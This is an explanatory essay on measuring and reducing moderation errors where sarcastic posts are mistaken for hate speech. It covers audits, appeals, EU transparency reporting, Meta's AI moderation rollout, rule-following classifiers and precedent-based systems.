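If reviewers and auditors in the invented example took all 50,000 jokes for hate speech but still recognised 90% of the other mistakes, no joke author would win an appeal, and reversals would fall from 7,000 to 4,500. An audit of a random sample of removals would find about 4.5% of them wrong, although 10% are. Neither the appeals nor the audit would reveal a problem with sarcasm, and a manager might take this agreement as confirmation that there is none.

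Comparing the two sources does not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues first tried an alarm that would go off if reversals exceeded the audit's upper limit for wrongful removals. Suppose the audit puts that limit at 60,000, with 97.5% confidence. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can exceed 60,000 only if the audit's limit was too low, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The alarm can detect a faulty audit or a miscount, but not bad moderation, because if the model gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the limit rises too.

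Agarwal and colleagues recommend more varied evaluators, tests designed to fool the model, and fresh test sets. They expect these to reduce shared misreadings but not eliminate them. For sarcasm, the best test set would be jokes whose writers have confirmed what they meant, because the labels wouldn't depend on a reviewer understanding the joke.

### Three ways to find the missing errors

The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which raters label a random sample of removed posts whether or not anybody appealed. Wrongly removed jokes are then as likely to be selected as any other removed post. A sample of 1,000 removals from the invented platform would contain about 50 harmless jokes, enough to estimate their share at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Training would require more examples. To find 500 jokes, raters would have to read about 10,000 removed posts, 9,000 of them hateful,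 which would take an expert who labels 300 posts a week about eight months. If the raters misread the jokes, the platform would pay for this work and still get the wrong labels for them.

Auditors should also sample the posts that the platform left alone. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined both labelled and random posts on the social network Bluesky, whose moderation service attaches labels such as "porn" or "rude". The researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with the service on 83.7%. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, a recall of 22%, which an audit of labelled posts alone would have missed. The recall figure is rough because the researchers judged the posts themselves and a thousand random posts may contain few harmful ones.

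A platform could instead use exploration, which means leaving up a small random share of the posts it would normally remove and watching how people respond. This provides a group of posts exempt from the usual decision, which contraction lacked, and the platform knows exactly how likely each post was to be exempt. If it leaves up one flagged post in a hundred, it can count each of those posts 100 times in training, which removes the weighting problem.

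On the invented platform, leaving up 1% of removals would expose readers to 10,000 posts, of which 9,000 would be hateful and 500 harmless sarcasm, or 18 hateful posts for every joke. The platform could limit the experiment to posts that scored just above the threshold, but the jokes it most needs to find may score 0.95. Readers' responses would also be selective, since some audiences report more than others. Raters can read a removed post in private, so exploration is worth the harm to readers only where readers know something that the raters do not. It would be hard to defend for threats or calls to violence.

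The remaining remedy is to use reviewers from the community concerned. Regular users of Ekşi Sözlük would probably recognise the taxi-driver joke, and Syrians in Turkey would probably recognise the fake sympathy for Syrians on the beach. A platform has to decide which of these communities to ask. People who post on a forum may enjoy its sarcastic hate and vote to restore it. Members of the group under attack may understand the attack better, but they have to read a lot of abuse. Small communities may also have too few willing reviewers.

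Better reviewers can't replace audits. If community reviewers restored 90% of the appealed jokes instead of half, the number restored would rise from 2,500 to 4,500, still only 9% of the 50,000. Most of the rest would stay hidden because their authors never appealed. Having the same reviewers check a random sample of removals would address both reviewer error and missing appeals, at the combined cost of better reviewers and audits.

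### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. It also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by language. In 2024 the European Commission adopted a reporting template under which platforms give accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content and explain how they calculated them.

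Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law does not define accuracy. A platform may have independent raters check a random sample, or it may report the share of decisions that nobody overturned. The invented platform could report 90% accuracy from an audit by careful raters, 95.5% from an audit by people who misread every joke, or 99.3% from its appeals. If it used appeals, rejecting more of them would raise the published figure. The law also does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues' check has nothing to test.

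According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later "confirmed as accurate". If those rates applied to the 112 million removals in the headline, about 2.5 million automated removals would have been wrong. The true number could be much higher if TikTok counted decisions as "confirmed" when the posts' authors never appealed.

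Facebook relies less on automation to remove hate speech than to remove most other content. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 923,388 removals for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025, of which 453,083 (49%) were automated, compared with 81% of removals for all violations. Facebook also demoted 48,115 posts for hateful conduct, almost all automatically, so that fewer people would see them. People who don't notice that their post was demoted are unlikely to appeal.

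The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in Europe appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This rate covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show how many of all decisions were wrong. If 10,000 out of a million authors appeal and 3,000 win, the reversal rate is 30% whether the million decisions contain 3,000 mistakes or 100,000.

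Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Outside reviewers therefore often disagree with the platforms, but we can infer little from this rate about ordinary decisions, because the people who bring disputes are unusually persistent and may have unusually strong cases.

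Settlement bodies also disagree with platforms about posts that are left up. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to keep content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). These cases also come from people who chose to complain. A platform that responded by removing more posts would satisfy these complainants but might also remove more jokes, whose authors mostly do not complain.

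### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. It promised to deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed current methods. Meta said that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. People would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The announcement includes no such promise for appeals over a single post, which is the kind of appeal a user would file after a joke was removed.

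Meta has since claimed more broadly that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations, in a statement reported by the *Guardian* and quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The language models may well handle satire better than the older classifiers, as Meta expects. But the figures come from Meta's own tests, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that no published account explains what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Like an overall false positive rate, the average could also hide worse performance on sarcasm.

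Employees who spoke anonymously to the *Guardian* in November 2026 gave a less favorable account. They said the AI systems misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had lost about half their staff, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a mistake. These employees see cases hidden in Meta's averages, but they may also see mostly the cases that went wrong, and some have colleagues who lost their jobs. Neither side has published data to settle the matter.

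The source of the training data is another reason to doubt the 13%. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, says Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers misread deadpan jokes, the models probably learned to do the same, and a test that took reviewers' decisions as the correct answers would not reveal the error.

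Replacing reviewers with models could also reduce how many errors come back as feedback. Meta has given language models about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If the invented platform let a model similar to its moderation model decide appeals, and that model recognised only one in ten of the appealed jokes, 500 of the 50,000 misread jokes would come back instead of 2,500.

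The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, has been cautiously positive about the plan. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce false positives and give users better explanations if it met its goals. In June 2026 the Board recommended more effective appeals for disabled accounts, with human review of difficult cases. Outside evidence on how appeals now work is thin. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't show that each decision was wrong or made by AI. Across all the platforms the group monitors, users reported appealing in 296 cases,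 and the group could document a reply in 98. Nobody knows how many of those replies came from a person.

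## Asking for reasons, context and written rules

If an appeal over the taxi-driver joke succeeds, the platform learns that the post was harmless, but not why. The model has to infer the reason from other labels and may get it wrong. To change what the feedback contains, the platform could have raters label sarcasm separately, ask them about anything their labels leave unclear, give the model written content rules, or keep decided cases as precedents. These methods address different problems, and none of them ensures that a rater will understand a joke.

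### Separate labels for sarcasm and hate

With a single label, the taxi-driver joke and a remark about the weather both count as harmless, and the fake sympathy for the Syrians on the beach counts the same as an open insult. A second label for sarcasm, like the one in *SarcasTraps*, separates the sarcastic comment from the literal one in each pair. To predict both labels, a model must represent sarcasm somehow, so the second label addresses the capacity failure, in which the model can't tell a joke from an attack.

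Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, tested the related idea of training a model on sarcasm before training it on hate speech. They added a small network on top of BERT, an older language model. They trained the combined model first on 104,161 Reddit comments labelled as sarcastic or not, then on 21,480 tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally on part of ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments.

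On the rest of ETHOS, the model with the sarcasm stage had a recall of 86.6% and a precision of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% and 73.4% for a model without it. For every 100 hateful comments, it therefore missed about 13 instead of 23, and wrongly flagged about 26 harmless ones instead of 28. The sarcasm stage may not explain the improvement, because the sample sizes in the paper suggest that the weaker model was trained on ETHOS alone, while the stronger one was also trained on all the hateful tweets.

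A fairer test used the tweets alone, with and without the sarcasm stage. Adding the stage raised precision from 62.6% to 67.0% and hardly changed recall. On implicit hate, where the hostility is indirect, it raised precision from 50.4% to 59.2% but lowered recall from 72.9% to 66.1%. For every 100 implicitly hateful tweets, the number of harmless tweets wrongly flagged fell from about 72 to 46, and the number of hateful tweets missed rose from 27 to 34.

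A platform could get much the same trade-off by raising the threshold. The chance that a randomly chosen hateful tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one doesn't depend on the threshold. On implicit hate, this chance rose from 69.4% to 69.9%, so the sarcasm stage made the model less likely to flag tweets but not much better at telling hateful ones from harmless ones.

The study doesn't report how often the model flagged harmless sarcasm. Cabrera and colleagues also treated every sarcastic Reddit comment as harmless, after keeping only those with more than ten upvotes and no downvotes. Upvotes show that readers liked a comment, but some communities like sarcastic hate. In another experiment, they assigned two labels, but by category, so all implicit hate counted as sarcastic. That model reached 92% precision on hate speech but did much worse on a separate dataset.

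Asking raters for separate sarcasm and hate labels can't correct a misreading either. A rater who misses the joke will mark the post "not sarcastic" and "hateful", so both labels will be wrong.

They also don't supply missing context. In the sarcasm stage, the model received each comment together with the one it replied to, but Cabrera and colleagues never compared this with giving it the comment alone. Context alone is not enough, since the Turkish encoders received each entry's title and still missed much of the sarcastic hate. A direct test would collect labels from raters who had read the thread, train the same model on those labels with and without the thread, and count the jokes each version removes.

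### Asking about what the feedback leaves open

Two robotics papers start from the question of which part of the goal the feedback has left unclear, which a moderation team could also ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it through the movement. The person always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays farther away. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to think about it.

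The paper models the probability of a demonstrated movement $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the term disappears whatever the value of $\theta_i$, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares about the feature.

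The method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to, so they probably neglected a feature that varies widely. Simulated movements, some made with attention to a feature and some without, show how much variation to expect in each case. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. The final fit gives little weight to the old demonstrations on that feature and to the new ones on the other features.

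Twelve people tried this on a real robot. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards in the test set. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without naming anything, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. Most of the benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Knowing which question a piece of feedback answers apparently mattered more than any improvement in the feedback itself.

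The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have no weight. It then shows the person two movements whose comparison should reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. A study with 12 people also found clear gains from starting the robot this way and from telling people which feature to watch. But the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in both user studies, so neither tested what happens when the robot asks people about the wrong feature.

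A moderation platform could use a similar approach to fill a gap in its labels, such as the shortage of absurd accusations described earlier. It could show raters two posts that differ only in whom they accuse of running the world, a religious group or taxi drivers, and ask which is more hateful. A few hundred answers would be more useful than thousands of labels on ordinary posts.

For this to work, somebody would first have to list the features that might matter. The robot had four relevant features and a reward that added them up, but absurdity, target and tone interact in a sarcastic post, and no program measures them reliably. The platform would also need another way to tell that raters had overlooked a feature, because raters don't produce the posts they label. Disagreement between raters is the obvious substitute, but when nearly all of them misread a deadpan joke, they agree as much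 as raters who are paying attention, so the system would not ask about the joke.

Telling people which feature to watch can also limit what a model learns. In the simulations, answers about one feature taught the robot nothing about how to balance it against the rest, and with the standard starting point the learned reward levelled off lower than it did with undirected questions. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. Raters who attended only to sarcasm could similarly teach a model that sarcasm excuses a post, but not that a sarcastic attack on Syrians is still an attack.

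### Rules that the model reads

A classifier's training labels determine what it classifies as hate speech. An alternative is to train a model to apply whatever content rules it receives along with the post. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, made by the company Zentropi. It has 9 billion parameters and outputs 1 if the post falls under the rules and 0 if it doesn't.

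A model given written rules may ignore them and guess from what usually counts as hate speech, so the researchers trained theirs on contradictory examples. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, they wrote five sets of rules, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five variants of each set with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same post could break one set of rules and comply with another, so a model that ignored the rules could not judge it correctly under both.

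This only works if each set of rules gives one clear answer. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model paraphrase a draft. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, and revised the draft until the labels nearly always matched (an F1 score above 0.9).

CoPE had 89% precision and 93% recall on hate speech when tested with posts and rule variants it had not seen in training, while GPT-4o had 97% precision and 78% recall. CoPE missed fewer hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged about 11 or 12 harmless posts for every 100 hateful ones in the test, compared with two or three for GPT-4o. On ETHOS, both models had an F1 score of 84%, but CoPE wrongly flagged about 22 harmless posts per 100 hateful ones and GPT-4o about 8. A platform mainly worried about removing jokes might prefer GPT-4o,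 even though it is a much larger model and costs more to run. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only English and used their own labels for the main hate speech test.

OpenAI has released a model for the same purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, it also takes written rules as input, but writes out several steps of reasoning before classifying the post. They did not test it.

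#### What a sarcasm exception would require

A platform using such a model could add a sentence to its rules: "Leave up sarcastic posts that attack no group." This removes one cause of error, because the model no longer has to infer the exception from labels. But it still has to recognise which posts the exception covers. GPT-4.1 was given a definition of hate speech and still wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm in *SarcasTraps*.

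CoPE may be particularly weak at applying an exception for sarcasm, because the exception depends on what the writer meant. Its training rules left out anything that required inferring an author's intentions, since people would apply such rules inconsistently.

A platform can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a narrower rule. If the rules prohibit only claims that an ethnic or religious group runs the world, the taxi-driver joke stays up because taxi drivers are not such a group, and the model doesn't need to detect the joke. This approach fails on the beach post, which literally says that tired people should enjoy the sea. A rule against saying so would also remove many sincerely kind posts.

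#### Rules compared with labels

Writing instructions is also quicker than labelling, at least for beginners. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience build filters for YouTube comments on political videos. Each person first labelled 100 comments by their own taste, and these labels were used to test the filters. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, one for labelling examples, one for writing keyword rules, and one for describing in plain language what a language model should remove.

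The plain-language instructions gave the best filters, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. Precision was about the same for all three tools, so the filters that caught more also removed more comments people had wanted to keep. Participants found labelling easiest when they knew an unwanted comment on sight but couldn't define it, which is how many people would describe hateful sarcasm. They also struggled to improve their instructions. Precision and recall often stopped rising within five minutes, and some people began pasting in comments the model had got wrong, which combined writing instructions with a form of labelling.

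Those results come from a short session with 2024 models. A newer comparison shows that the order reverses with tens of thousands of expert labels.

### Decided cases as precedents

Courts often apply a general rule by comparing a new case with old ones. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a moderation system on this idea at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company where they work. A model called NoteCap reduces each post to a structured summary that includes the main claim, the topic, the type of expression and six to eight fragments quoted from the original. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers so that the system can measure how similar two posts are. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.

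Each case has a label and its own similarity threshold. If a new post is similar enough to the case, the case adds one vote for its label. The label with the most votes wins, and the post goes to a person if no case qualifies. Cases whose risk is only implicit get higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts. Suppose the 16 cases closest to the taxi-driver joke are three jokes and 13 hateful posts. If all 16 vote, the platform removes the joke. If the thresholds exclude 11 of the hateful posts, the joke stays up by three votes to two.

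New cases come from the system's own past decisions. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch enters the library if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. When the content rules change, moderators find and relabel the affected cases, and no model needs retraining.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which experts had sorted into one safe level and three levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, such as one for factual accounts of one person that don't generalise to a whole sex. The exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table shows the share of safe posts that each method failed to recognise as safe, calculated from the published recall. For CaseLaw, this includes any safe posts it referred to a human reviewer.

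| Method | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the rules in its prompt | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Language model with examples that stay fixed | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Language model fine-tuned on labels | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with retrieved examples) | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| CaseLaw | 11.7% | 12.0% |

The model given only the rules handled the change, but it was wrong about nearly half of the safe posts both before and after it. The fine-tuned model was much better until the rules changed. One would expect that decline from a model that had learned the old boundary, and retraining it on the revised labels might have closed much of the gap. CaseLaw also needed new labels, which experts supplied for the cases in its library.

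Much of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from the summaries. In a separate test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, the system failed to recognise 31% of the safe posts when it compared the original text, and 12% when it compared NoteCap's summaries. The method therefore corrects for poor representations of posts as well as outdated labels. The researchers list sarcasm among the cues the summaries should preserve, but report no results for sarcastic posts.

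Performance depends heavily on the contents of the library. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the average F1 score fell from 83.8 to 64.0. It fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. Harmless sarcasm could easily be scarce even in a library with equal numbers for every label, because most safe posts aren't jokes. The 95% check would not reveal or prevent this scarcity. A batch of 1,000 cases could include 20 jokes, all wrongly labelled hateful, and still pass with 98% agreement.

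### Where the error goes

Written rules do not eliminate reward misspecification, because a rule may not express what the designers mean and the model may not follow it. CoPE, for example, learned to follow rules from labels, which can be flawed. Somebody still has to decide whether a rule is well written and whether the model has followed it.

The wording of a rule can be wrong. A rule that exempts "posts mocking conspiracy theories" protects the taxi-driver joke, but also a post that repeats a conspiracy theory about Jews in a mocking tone. Adding conditions to exclude that post may also exclude some jokes.

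The examples used to check the wording of the rules may not reveal that a model treats sarcasm as hate speech. If few of the examples are harmless jokes, the model can remove every joke and still score well. A team that then edits the rules until the score rises is fitting them to the test set by hand, and most of its edits will concern posts that aren't jokes.

Finally, the people or models who judge compliance may misread the joke. CoPE's procedure for finding unclear wording can miss this error because people reviewed only posts that were labelled differently under two versions of the rules. If the labelling tool mistook a deadpan joke for hate speech under both versions, the labels matched and nobody reviewed the post. A model trained on those labels has learned too narrow a meaning of "sarcastic", so adding an exception for sarcastic posts to the rules won't protect the deadpan ones.

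Defenders of written rules can reply that these errors are at least easier to find and fix. Anyone can read a paragraph of rules and object to a sentence in it, but wrong labels are hard to find among thousands of right ones. An edited rule also applies to the next post, while new labels may take many rounds to change what a model does. CoPE's results on rule variants that were not in its training data are reasonable evidence that such edits can work without retraining, at least when the change concerns something stated in the post.

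This is a good reason to prefer written rules for disputes about where the line should be. They help less when everyone agrees on the line and the model has misinterpreted the post. CoPE outputs a single digit with no explanation, so someone whose joke was removed can read the rule but can't find out why the model classified the joke as a violation. CaseLaw can show which earlier cases decided the vote, along with the moderators' reasons for them, so someone who appeals has something more specific to dispute.
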